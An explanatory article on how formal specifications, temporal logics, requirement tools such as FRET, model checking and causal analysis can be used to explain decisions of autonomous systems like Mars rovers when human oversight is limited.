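# Explaining autonomous decisions with formal specifications when human oversight is limited

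## What does it take to explain a decision that nobody could stop?

Autonomous systems make decisions without waiting for an operator. Some, such as planetary rovers, satellites, underwater vehicles and drones in mines, work in places or at speeds where no person could step in even if somebody were watching. People can still tell such a system beforehand what it should do, and ask afterwards why it did what it did. Some methods for answering that question use formal specifications, which are statements of required behaviour written in a language with exact mathematical meaning so that a machine can check them.

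Suppose a Mars rover's plan for the day contains a drive, followed by a twenty-minute film of dust devils that may run at any time between 13:30 and 14:00. The rover is out of contact with Earth all afternoon. When its data arrive the next day, the drive is complete and the film is missing, although no part of the rover has failed. The operator preparing the next plan asks why the rover left the film out.

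On older missions, the commands would have explained much of what a rover did. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how Mars rovers used to follow a master sequence, a list of steps with fixed times and a fixed order. Operators padded those times heavily, and activities on the Curiosity rover took on average 28 percent less time than allotted. Since October 2023, the Perseverance rover has instead carried the On Board Planner, software that builds the schedule on Mars from the time windows and constraints that operators send. It moves activities earlier or later as conditions change. If an activity has waited too long past its start time, the software vetoes it and tries to place it elsewhere in the schedule.

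The planner makes such choices often. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports 257 plans over 429 sols (Martian days) up to January 2025, and 6,917 rounds of onboard scheduling. The planner therefore averaged about 27 rounds for each plan people sent, too many for anyone on Earth to approve one by one.

### What limits oversight

Limited oversight here means that people can set rules beforehand and review decisions afterwards, but cannot intervene in time to change them. Distance is the most familiar cause. A message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on their positions, according to *Verification for space robotics* by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues. Even if an operator on Earth replied instantly to a problem on Mars, the reply would arrive 8 to 48 minutes after the problem began.

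In practice the wait is usually longer, because contact is intermittent. Perseverance sends 99.9 percent of its science data through orbiters, according to the *Telecommunications* page of JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover. The data have to wait until an orbiter passes overhead. Working hours on the two planets also drift apart, since the Martian day is 37 minutes longer. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes the result for Curiosity, which has to wait until the next Martian day to carry out commands that arrive near the end of the current one.

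Signal delay is negligible for a satellite in low Earth orbit, so the main constraint is the contact window. *KSATlite 10 years*, written by Merlin for a company that operates ground stations, puts a typical contact at about eight minutes, after which the satellite is out of contact until it reaches another station. Relay satellites can fill the gaps, but often with less bandwidth. NASA's 2026 overview of ground systems for small satellites gives a maximum of 9.6 kilobits per second through current low-orbit relays, compared with 3 megabits per second or more through a ground station. An operator using such a relay may have constant contact but see only a small part of the satellite's state.

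Events can also be over before anyone has a chance to intervene. Before Perseverance landed, JPL's *The Mars Relay Network Connects Us to NASA's Martian Explorers* said that the signal confirming the landing would reach Earth 11 minutes and 22 seconds after the fact. On Earth, fast events can have the same effect without a signal delay. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a research workshop, compare autonomous systems partly by "human take-over time", which is how quickly a person would have to take control if asked, and found large differences between their case studies.

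These causes add up to a simple test. Oversight of a decision is limited when

time for news to arrive + time to decide + time for a command to return > time before the decision takes effect.

The test applies to individual decisions rather than whole machines. Nobody can stop a veto that the rover's planner makes at 13:52 during an afternoon without contact, but the operators can easily cancel a drive they have planned for next week.

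What an explanation can achieve depends on when it comes. Before the decision, it can still change the outcome. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes tools on the ground that predict how the onboard scheduler may behave with a given plan. If such a tool had shown that a late drive would push out the film, the operator could have widened the film's window. During the decision, no human is there to read an explanation, but the software can check its actions against rules, fall back to something safe, and store its reasons for a choice while they are still in memory. After the decision, an explanation can improve the next plan, expose a fault or help settle who was responsible, though operators often have to piece it together from telemetry (the measurements and event messages that a remote system sends home).

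### What counts as an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Its central finding is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Miller calls what happened the fact and what the questioner expected the foil.

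Which explanation is useful depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. An operator might ask why the rover left out the film. It didn't start the film at 13:30 because the drive was still going, and it didn't start it at 14:30 because the operators' own window closed at 14:00. There was a film yesterday but not today because yesterday's plan had no drive. All three answers are correct, but the one about the window is the most useful to an operator who wants the film tomorrow, because the window is easy to change. A contrastive answer is also easier to produce, because it has to cover only the difference between fact and foil, not the whole causal history.

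There is some direct evidence that people ask contrastive questions about automated plans. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 15 people saw plans from three scenarios and asked 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151, about 90 percent of the total, were classed as contrastive questions about a particular choice in the plan. The study is small, and the figure depends on how one interprets the most common type of question. In 75 of the questions, the participant asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", a foil that adds very little to the question. Some philosophers whom Miller cites hold that certain why-questions have no foil and merely ask how a fact came about, and they could classify many of those 75 that way. The missing film belongs to a clearer type, in which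 an expected action is absent, which accounted for 17 questions.

An explanation in this sense is easy to confuse with three other things that people may offer when someone asks about the film.

A guarantee such as "The planner never starts an activity that would drain the battery below its limit" covers every possible run. Engineers can prove this before launch for a model of the planner. It holds whether or not the film ran and contains no information about that afternoon.

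A log records what happened: "13:52, drive ended, 22 minutes late. 13:52, film vetoed. Charge 61 percent." *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* relays Winfield and Jirotka's proposal that robots carry an "ethical black box", the counterpart of an aircraft's flight recorder. Such a record is indispensable, but the order of its entries does not establish what caused each event. A cold camera motor, for example, might have caused the veto that followed the late drive.

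The explanation gives the cause and what would have happened without it: "The drive ended 22 minutes late, which left eight minutes for a twenty-minute film. Had the drive ended on time, the film would have run."

A justification gives reasons why the decision was a good one, but may not describe how the system reached it. "The film can wait a day, and the time after 14:00 was needed for a relay pass" is a justification. It could be true even if the planner had dropped the film because of a wrong setting. Waldram reports six anomalies involving activity failures under the new planner, and one contributing cause was a similar error in how the ground model encoded which activities may run in parallel. A sensible-sounding justification would leave such an error in place for the next plan.

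It matters a great deal whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it cites what actually produced the decision and not merely something consistent with it. Miller observes that when the goal is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true one. But an operator who must act on the explanation the next morning would be better off with the true one.

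### Who is asking

The rover's operator needs an answer quickly because preparing a plan took 6.5 hours on average, according to Waldram. Identifying one constraint that the operator can relax is more useful than giving a full account of the scheduler.

Engineers ask whether the software behaved as designed, and they want the details that the operator skips: parameter values, the software version, and the order of internal events. They also ask how the system makes decisions in general. Krarup and colleagues recall an automated drilling project in which users at first asked mainly about the planner's model as a whole. Once the users trusted the model, they asked about single actions.

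A scientist mostly wants to know what became of the observation and how to get it. Surprises can be welcome. Waldram reports that the planner once ran a dust devil film two hours ahead of plan, at a better time for catching one, and the scientist was delighted. The mission told its scientists that the planner may shift the timing of their activities, but that they still control the content and the hours in which an activity may run.

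A regulator or a court instead asks whether somebody failed in a duty. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) compares this to a doctor's wrong diagnosis. The error alone does not show that the doctor was negligent, so a court needs to know how the doctor arrived at it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) adds that a system subject to certification may have to account for its choices after an accident or a near miss. Regulators may also examine the engineering behind the decision. Farrell and colleagues mention whether the developers tested enough and whether their simplified models were appropriate. A regulator may therefore need the guarantee and the log as much as the explanation.

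*IEEE P7001* presents a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems that defines levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A single text seems unlikely to serve all of them, but the explanations for each group can draw on the same underlying material if it is precise enough for a program to process.

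### Specifications, traces and checks

The material for an explanation starts with the trace, the time-ordered record of a system's states, inputs and actions. A formal specification divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. As Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, a system satisfies a specification when every trace it can produce is acceptable.

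Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for writing these specifications. It treats time as a sequence of steps and adds a few operators to ordinary logic. For statements p and q, evaluated at a given step:

- G p ("always") is true if p holds at this step and at every later one.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p holds at this step or at some later one.
- X p ("next") is true if p holds at the following step.
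- p U q ("until") is true if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

LTL cannot express quantities such as minutes or degrees. Engineers can use signal temporal logic (STL) for requirements that involve measurements and time limits, such as that a temperature must recover within ten minutes.

A rule for the rover might be:

G(low_battery → ¬drive)

The arrow stands for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", so the formula means that at every step, if the battery is low, the rover is not driving. The variable low_battery is true whenever the charge is below 40 percent, the minimum that Waldram mentions for planning drives. The table shows two invented four-step traces, A and B, in which the battery runs down in the same way.

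| Step | Charge | low_battery | A: drive | A: low_battery → ¬drive | B: drive | B: low_battery → ¬drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | false | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | 46% | false | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | 39% | true | false | true | true | **false** |
| 3 | 38% | true | false | true | false | true |

An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and the second is false. At steps 0 and 1 the battery is not low, so the statement is true whatever the rover does. At step 2 the battery is low, so the statement is true in trace A, where the rover has stopped, and false in trace B, where it is still driving. Because G requires the statement to be true at every step, trace A satisfies the formula and trace B violates it, even though the rover in trace B stops one step later.

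The two verdicts differ in strength because logicians normally define LTL over infinite sequences, and a log is finite. Trace B breaks the rule whatever happens later, whereas trace A shows only that the rover has kept the rule so far. By contrast, a finite log can confirm a formula such as F transmit ("the rover eventually transmits") but never refute it, since the rover might still transmit later.

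Trace A also does not show why the rover stopped at step 2. The battery rule may have stopped it, or it may have reached its destination. A rover that never moved would satisfy the formula too.

Engineers can learn about runs that have not happened yet through model checking, an automatic search through every behaviour of a model for one that breaks a specification. Suppose the model lets the rover test its battery only before a drive begins, and a drive can last three steps. The search would then find trace B. Such a trace is called a counterexample, and it shows engineers exactly how the rule can fail. If the search finishes without finding one, the rule holds for the model. Whether it holds for the rover depends on how well the model matches the rover, and Sogokon and colleagues stress that a poor match makes the result meaningless. They also note that the search is fully automatic for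 models with discrete states, but that continuous motion generally forces engineers to approximate.

Cardoso and colleagues applied model checking to a BDI agent that controlled a simulated Curiosity rover. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its plans from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. One property they verified has the form G(move_to_A → F believes_patrolling_A), which means that whenever the agent sets off for waypoint A, it eventually believes that it is patrolling there.

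The same team also used a runtime monitor, a program that checks a running system's trace against a specification. Theirs intercepted commands to the wheels and checked that the speed did not exceed 10 in a turn or 15 in a straight line. The team chose these limits from simulator tests. A monitor needs no model of the whole system, so it is practical for components whose inner workings are hidden, but its verdict covers only the run it observes.

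That restriction matters for why-questions. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a goal by the shortest route. A single trace shows whether the robot reached the goal, but checking whether a shorter route existed requires comparing that trace with others. The operator's question about the dust devils also requires a comparison. The rover's log records only what happened on the afternoon when the film did not run, so a model has to supply what would have happened if it had.

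## How is intended behaviour turned into a formal specification?

Engineers usually start with a sentence in a requirements document rather than a formula such as G(low_battery → ¬drive). Someone has to decide exactly what that sentence means before a machine can check it. Any later explanation that uses the formula depends on that decision.

The requirement "If the battery is low, the rover shall stop driving within two minutes" is ambiguous, even though it sets a numerical time limit. The two minutes could run once, from the moment the charge drops below 40 percent, or start again at every moment while the battery is low.

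### From English to logic

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is an open-source program that makes engineers settle such questions as they write. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes FRET's input language, FRETISH, a restricted form of English in which every sentence has one exact meaning. Each sentence consists of fields in a fixed order, and the table shows the main ones, filled in for the rover.

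| Field | What it specifies | Rover rule | If left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the rule applies, such as "in safe mode" | (left out) | The rule applies throughout the run |
| Condition | The event or state that calls for the response | upon low_battery | The response needs no trigger |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | Rover | (mandatory) |
| Timing | When the response must happen | within 2 minutes | "Eventually" |
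| Response | What must be true | satisfy !drive | (mandatory) |

With the keyword "shall" after the component, and an exclamation mark for "not", the whole rule is:

upon low_battery Rover shall within 2 minutes satisfy !drive

FRET's default timing, "eventually", is a problem because a finite log can never refute it. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects that used FRET. In one, on a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, 17 of the 20 requirements specified "eventually" or no timing. A log of a failed grasp could not, on its own, show that the arm had violated any of those 17.

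FRET builds the formula in steps. The timing and response give F[0,2] ¬drive, which is true if the rover is not driving now or at one of the next two steps, with one step per minute. The word "upon" then adds a trigger, the step at which low_battery changes from false to true:

G((¬low_battery ∧ X low_battery) → X F[0,2] ¬drive) ∧ (low_battery → F[0,2] ¬drive)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The long first part covers a battery that becomes low during the run, and the short last part covers one that is low from the start. In *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), FRET produces a formula of the same form for a robot that helps people dress and must take corrective action within 30 seconds.

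If the engineer writes "whenever" instead of "upon", the formula is shorter and stricter:

G(low_battery → F[0,2] ¬drive)

Suppose the battery becomes low at minute 1. The rover pauses at minute 2 to photograph the ground ahead, then drives on until minute 6. In the table, a dash means the formula requires no stop from that minute onwards.

| Minute | low_battery | drive | "Upon": stop within 2 minutes? | "Whenever": stop within 2 minutes? |
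|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | – | – |
| 1 | true | true | yes | yes |
| 2 | true | false | – | yes |
| 3 | true | true | – | **no** |
| 4 | true | true | – | yes |
| 5 | true | true | – | yes |
| 6 | true | false | – | yes |

With "upon", the rover must stop only once, and the pause for the photograph counts. With "whenever", a new two-minute limit starts at every step, and the rover breaks the rule at minute 3 because it is still driving at minutes 4 and 5. In ordinary English, "if the battery is low" probably suggests the lasting state, but FRETISH treats "if" and "when" as synonyms for "upon" (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*). An engineer who keeps the "if" therefore gets the weaker rule.

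Neither formula requires the rover to stay stopped. Even under the "whenever" formula, it could drive for two minutes, pause for one, and repeat this until the battery was flat. Engineers who want a lasting stop could instead forbid driving whenever the battery has been low for two minutes. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) contains a condition of this type, which applies once a robot's current consumption and the wind speed have stayed above set thresholds for some time.

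Someone also has to decide what vague words mean. Chakraborty and colleagues started from 146 English requirements from a hazard analysis of the dressing robot. They turned "timely" into 5 time steps in one rule and 30 seconds in another, and "high accuracy" into a probability of at least 0.9. These figures came from an expert's experience of laboratory experiments, and clarifying the requirements took about ten hours of discussion. If the robot acts after 31 seconds, a full explanation of the violation would include how the 30-second limit was chosen.

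### Patterns for space missions

Many requirements have the same shape, so engineers can often start from a pattern, a formula with blanks for the events and places. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) examined whether 28 existing patterns for robots suit space missions. They reviewed 30 sources found through Google Scholar and NASA's technical reports server, and extracted 116 requirements from 14 of them. The missions include Perseverance and its landing system, the BepiColombo mission to Mercury, an inflatable module for the International Space Station, CubeSats (small satellites), and three free-flying robots aboard the station (Astrobee, Int-Ball2 and SPHERES).

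The team wrote each requirement in FRETISH and looked for an existing pattern that fitted. They found one for 41 of the requirements, mostly patterns in which one event calls for another. A further 52 needed a variant of an existing pattern, usually because the rule applied only in a certain operating mode. Another 18 led to five new patterns:

| New pattern | Requirements | What it requires | Example |
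|---|---|---|---|
| Phases | 11 | Each phase eventually ends, and the next one then begins | Launch, separation and transfer of the inflatable module |
| Transmit | 3 | When the links are up and data are waiting, keep sending until all are sent | Astrobee sending large files through its dock |
| Reconnect | 1 | When a link is down, keep trying until all links are up | Astrobee after a loss of signal |
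| Stay in perimeter | 2 | During an action, remain within set bounds | SPHERES inside a two-metre cube |
| Keep-out zone | 1 | During an action, stay out of set areas | Astrobee in flight |

The remaining five were a variant of Transmit and four requirements that the team left for further study.

The Reconnect pattern shows how a small choice of operator can matter when a system is out of contact. For two links k1 and k2 and a reconnection procedure R, it is:

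G((¬k1 ∨ ¬k2) → (R W (k1 ∧ k2)))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and W is a weaker form of "until" that does not require the awaited event ever to happen. With the ordinary U, if the relay at the other end had stopped working, the robot would violate the rule even if it kept trying forever.

The team also showed the new patterns to five experts, including people from NASA and the Japanese space agency JAXA. After discussing the Phases pattern, the team changed its original "whenever" to "upon", because a phase begins at a particular moment. Almost all the experts pointed out that the catalogue had no patterns for handling errors, tolerating faults or recovering from failures. This is a serious gap for explanation, because operators will most often ask about failures. Several also wanted time limits, for example on how long a robot may try to reconnect before doing something else.

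Many of the 116 requirements began as descriptive sentences in papers, such as one about a blue light that shows astronauts the microphone is on. These sentences often left out timing, so the team inferred it. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of the kinds of rules missions need than of the exact rules used in flight.

### Choosing a logic

With fixed time steps, LTL can express a short deadline without extra operators, because F[0,2] p is shorthand for p ∨ X p ∨ X X p. Other requirements need a different logic.

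Rules about physical quantities call for STL. With a limit of −40 degrees, the rule that a temperature must recover within ten minutes becomes:

G(temperature < −40 → F[0,10] temperature ≥ −40)

STL works directly on measured signals in continuous time. One version gives a margin instead of true or false, so engineers can see how narrowly a system kept a rule. *STLSat* (2026) describes STL as the de facto standard for requirements on systems that combine software with physical processes, but says it still lacks mature, fast tools for checking whether a set of formulas can all be true at once.

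LTL also cannot express that something remains possible, such as "the rover can always get back to the lander", because this concerns routes that the rover may never take. Sogokon and colleagues give an example of this kind and express it in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures. For the rover, the formula would be AG EF at_lander, where AG means "at every point on every path" and EF means "on at least one path, eventually".

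Probabilistic logics let a specification state how likely a behaviour must be. One requirement from an aircraft project in the study by Mavridou and colleagues is that the detector must report any runway intrusion within ten time steps with a probability above 0.9999. Such a rule suits sensors better than an absolute one, but it makes explanation harder. Because the rule allows rare misses, a single missed intrusion does not break it, and the rule cannot explain why that miss occurred.

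Mavridou and colleagues added a probability field to FRETISH and could then express 334 of 391 requirements from the literature, public repositories and that aircraft project. Most of the rest failed because of limits the language already had. FRET's time windows must start at zero, so an engineer can write "within 20 minutes" but not "between 10 and 20 minutes from now". FRETISH also cannot express "for every robot", which several experts consulted by Etumi and colleagues would need for swarms and satellite constellations.

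Research on autonomous robots relies heavily on temporal logic. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 117 modelled the robot as a set of states with transitions between them. Ninety papers stated the required properties in temporal logic, and another 21 used a probabilistic temporal logic. Model checking appeared in 130 papers, runtime verification (using monitors to check the system as it runs) in 24, and theorem proving (constructing a mathematical proof with the help of software) in 18.

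Model checking also ranked first in a 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, which covered work up to 2018. Since then, the share of papers that combine several formal methods has risen from 13 to 17 percent. Runtime verification has grown substantially since 2013 and now ranks second. Azaiez and colleagues also report more use of probabilistic verification and synthesis, which generates a plan or controller directly from a specification. In 31 papers, researchers applied formal methods to neural networks or similar components.

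These comparisons are rough because the newer survey used broader search terms and more sources, and counted probabilistic logics separately. It also searched for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name, which may have inflated their share. The survey counts papers, so it is weak evidence of what engineers use on working machines.

### Checking the specification itself

A precise formula can still misstate the intended behaviour, so engineers check specifications as well as systems. Simulation is the simplest check. FRET can plot a rule's variables over time and show whether the rule still holds when the engineer changes them. An engineer who tried the trace with the photograph stop would see that the rule still held, and might realise that "upon" was the wrong word.

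A consistency check tests whether any trace can satisfy every rule. *LTLGuard* (2026), which presents a tool that uses language models to write formulas, gives an example of conflicting rules: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Any two of these can hold together, but not all three. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true, can detect the conflict. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) explains that a solver can also return a conflicting subset for engineers to repair.

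A solver can also check whether one rule implies another by testing whether the first can hold while the second fails. This check could help even specialists. Etumi and colleagues describe their keep-out pattern, G(a → ¬l), as stricter than an older pattern, G(a → G ¬l), where a is an action and l means being in the forbidden area. But under the usual meaning of G, which covers the present step and all later ones, the older pattern is stricter because it bans the robot from the area permanently from the first such action onward.

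Consistent rules may still be impossible to follow, because a rover cannot choose its circumstances. Suppose one rule forbids driving with a low battery, and another requires the rover to drive to shelter whenever a storm approaches. The rover can obey both on a calm day, but no software can obey both if a storm approaches while the battery is low. A set of rules is realizable if some implementation could satisfy all of them whatever the environment does. If the rules are unrealizable and oversight is limited, the system may have to break one when nobody is available to choose which.

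Chakraborty and colleagues found such a conflict in the dressing robot's rules. One rule required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, but two others required it to use several channels of communication before confirming. They proposed a repair but did not report whether the revised rules passed. Some of their other checks timed out, and one crashed.

A rule can also hold vacuously, meaning only because its condition never occurs. If somebody defined a low battery as 4 percent instead of 40, and the rover always shut down at 10 percent, every run would satisfy the battery rule and the result would be worthless. To catch this, the tool in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) tests whether the condition can occur in the model. Mavridou and colleagues placed FRET's probability field after the condition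 for the same reason. If the probability applied to the whole sentence, a rule with a rare condition could meet its target even if the response always failed.

Translating requirements into logic can introduce errors. To test their translation, Mavridou and colleagues ran the generated formulas on random models and compared the verdicts with separately computed ones. They found that an early version of the translation imposed no constraint in a mode that never ended, so a rule for safe mode would not have applied to a spacecraft that never left it. Tests on real hardware can also reveal mistakes in the requirements themselves, as Farrell and colleagues found when they ran monitors on the grasping arm.

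No automatic check can establish that a well-formed rule is the one people wanted. One requirement in the space catalogue requires at least one side of an aircraft's flight guidance system to be the "pilot flying side". Its formal version is PilotFlying <= 1. If PilotFlying counts those sides, the formula requires at most one, so it holds even when there are none.

An explanation inherits errors like this because a program derives it from the formula, not the original sentence. Suppose the rover drives on after its photograph stop until the battery is flat, and the operator asks whether it followed the battery rule. Under the "upon" version, the program would correctly answer that the rover stopped within two minutes, as required. The operator might then waste time looking for a battery fault when the mistake was in the wording of the rule.

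## How can a formula and a trace answer the question "why"?

Even a well-worded rule does not explain a decision by itself. Trace A, the log of a rover that stopped when its battery ran low, satisfies the battery rule G(low_battery → ¬drive) but does not show why the rover stopped. A program that has both the rule and the log can test what would have happened if the rover had kept driving, or search for the values that would have made driving a violation. If the drive was impossible from the start, the program can look for conflicting rules. If nobody has written a rule, it can try to infer one from recorded behaviour.

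### Trying out the alternative

When a system has dozens of rules, it helps to know first which ones mattered at the moment in question. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (Brindise and Langbort, 2023) presents an algorithm that labels each rule, and each part of a rule, as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at a given step. An "if … then" statement is inactive while its condition is false. In the rover's log, low_battery → ¬drive is inactive at steps 0 and 1 and becomes active at step 2, when the battery runs low. The algorithm needs the complete plan. For a plan of n steps and a formula nested L levels deep, the number of evaluations grows at worst like (2n)^(L−1), which is manageable for short rules. An active rule is not necessarily the cause of what the rover did, since the rover may have stopped at step 2 because it had arrived.

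Contrastive replay tests the alternative in the operator's question. If the operator asks why the rover stopped rather than driving on, the program changes drive to true at step 2 and checks the rule again.

| Step | low_battery | drive, as logged | drive, replayed | Battery rule in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true | kept |
| 1 | false | true | true | kept |
| 2 | true | false | **true** | **broken** |
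| 3 | true | false | false | kept |

The answer is that driving at step 2 would have broken the battery rule, because the battery was low. Finding this answer requires only the log, the rules and the operator's alternative. For a rule this simple, it takes a single pass through the trace.

However, the replay changes one value and leaves the rest as recorded. If the rover had driven at step 2, it would have had less charge at step 3 and been in a different place. These differences don't affect the verdict at step 2, but they would matter for a rule such as "reach the lander before dusk". To check such a rule, the program needs a model that works out how the change affects later steps.

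*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) uses such a model to explain a planner that must choose between LTL rules when it cannot satisfy them all. Each rule has a priority and a weight. The planner never breaks a rule of higher priority to satisfy rules of lower priority, however many there are. Among rules of equal priority, it compares total weights, so a rule with weight 3 outweighs two rules with weight 1 each.

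Their example is a robot that goes shopping for its owner with two rules:

F(left_store ∧ holding)

G ¬(left_store ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

The first is the errand, to leave the store at some point while holding the object. The second forbids shoplifting and has the higher priority. The robot has too little money, so it leaves with nothing, and the owner asks why it didn't leave with the object. The program answers in four steps:

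1. It checks the premise. If the robot did leave with the object, the program points this out and stops.
2. It searches the model for any course of action in which the robot leaves with the object. If there is none, it answers that this was impossible.
3. It adds "leave with the object" as a new rule that outranks all the others, and plans again. The result is the best alternative, meaning the one that satisfies the original rules as well as possible.
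4. It lists the rules that the actual run and the alternative would each break, with evidence.

Here the actual run breaks the errand rule, and the alternative, in which the robot picks up the object and walks out, breaks the rule against shoplifting. The program looks for the smallest set of facts that would prove a violation to somebody who knows the rule but did not see the run. For the alternative, these are three facts about its last step: the robot has left the store, is holding the object and has not bought it.

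The third step keeps the comparison fair. "Leave with the object" does not specify how, and almost any decision looks good next to a bad enough alternative. In a version with two objects, the robot can afford a pair of glasses or a watch but not both, and it buys the glasses. When the owner asks why it didn't leave with both, it replies that it could have, "but that would have violated more important rules". If the owner asks how, it describes buying the watch and taking the glasses without paying for them.

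The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of rules, among other things. The method also assumes that every action has exactly one possible outcome, but the same command can move a rover on loose sand by different distances.

Whether the answer is faithful depends on how the system made its decision. The shop planner's explanation uses the same rules and model that produced the plan, so it gives the real reasons for the choice. For the rover, the replay shows only that driving on would have been forbidden. If the rover stopped because it had arrived, the same answer would justify the stop without giving the actual reason for it, and the operator might charge the battery unnecessarily.

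### Finding the values that decided the verdict

Replay identifies the rule that an alternative would break, but when the rule is long and the trace has thousands of steps, it can still be hard to see which values broke it. In 2009, *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, presented a method for engineers who check hardware designs at IBM. Before looking for a bug in the design, these engineers need to know when the formula failed and which of its conditions was responsible.

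The method treats a trace as a grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each step, and looks for the entries that caused the first failure. An entry is critical if flipping it alone stops the trace from breaking the formula. Of the eight entries in the replayed trace above, only the two at step 2, low_battery and drive, are critical. Flipping an entry at step 0 or 1 doesn't prevent the failure at step 2, and step 3 comes after the failure. The operator's question assumes that the rover drives on, so the low battery is the remaining reason.

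Suppose there is also a rule about dust storms, G(storm → ¬drive), and a storm arrives at step 2, just as the battery runs low. Either rule alone would have forbidden the drive.

| low_battery at step 2 | storm at step 2 | Would driving at step 2 break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | Yes, both (what happened) |
| false | true | Yes, the storm rule |
| true | false | Yes, the battery rule |
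| false | false | No |

Flipping either value alone no longer reverses the verdict. Lawyers use a "but-for" test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, neither the battery nor the storm was a cause, which is clearly wrong.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause deals with such cases by applying the but-for test while holding other variables fixed. In outline, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

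1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that changing X from x to x′ while holding W fixed prevents the outcome.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. (X may combine several variables.)

The definition has three versions, which differ mainly in the values at which W can be held fixed. The original 2001 version and a 2005 update allow values that did not occur, with safeguards against spurious causes. One can therefore suppose that there was no storm. Then only the battery rule forbids the drive, and a full battery would permit it, so the low battery is a cause. By the same reasoning, the storm is also a cause. Beer and colleagues base their method on the original version, so it would mark both as causes.

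*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held fixed only at the values they actually had. The storm therefore has to stay in place when the battery level is changed, so neither the low battery nor the storm is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it.

The modified version is more informative for an operator who wants to get the rover moving. Suppose the two rules were replaced by one that forbade driving only when the battery was low and a storm was blowing. Charging the battery would then be enough. Under the original version, the battery and the storm are each a cause whether there are two rules or one. Under the modified version, each is a cause by itself with the single rule, where one change is enough, and they form a joint cause with the two rules, where both have to change.

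*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a way to express the difference as a number, called the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause critical. The low battery scores 1 when it is the only obstacle and 1/2 when there is also a storm.

The explanation so far covers only the rules, but the rover's software may apply them in a particular order. Suppose it checks the battery first and skips the weather check once it has a reason to stop. Then the low battery stopped the rover, and the storm would have stopped it otherwise. Halpern discusses a well-known philosophical example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later, but most people say Suzy broke it.

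To get this result, Halpern adds variables that record whose rock hit the bottle. For the rover, we can similarly add a variable for each check that records whether it issued a stop. The weather check did not issue one. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose the battery is full, the rover drives on, so the low battery is a cause under all three versions and the storm is not. This answer describes the software accurately but is of little use to the operator, because if the operator charges the battery, the weather check will run and the rover will stay where it is.

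The formulas and the trace are identical whether the software runs both checks or only the first. To tell which it does, the program needs a causal model of the software or a record of its reasoning, such as the logs that some agents keep. The choice of variables in that model also affects the answer. In Halpern's example of a forest fire, where lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start it, the modified version treats the two as a joint cause. If the model has separate variables for a fire from both sources and a fire from only one, the lightning and the match are each a cause on their own. Halpern considers this reasonable, because including those variables suggests that the modeller cares how the fire started. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right.

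Beer and colleagues show that computing exact causes for a single trace is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially. They therefore use an approximation whose running time grows only linearly with the length of the formula and of the trace. It finds every true cause but sometimes adds a false one, as it did for the formula a U (b U c), where it marked one entry too many. On three formulas based on real specifications, it found exactly the right causes. For a trace of 5,000 steps, it took under 2 seconds with one of these formulas and 20 seconds with another. With the most complicated formula, it took 70 seconds for 1,000 steps.

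IBM built the method into RuleBase PE, its verification software, which displays the causes as red dots on every counterexample. *Causality and Responsibility* (2016) still describes it as an integral part of that software. Because the method needs only a formula and a trace, engineers can use it with any model checker or on traces from simulations. For the same reason, the red dots show which values broke the rule, but not why the hardware produced them.

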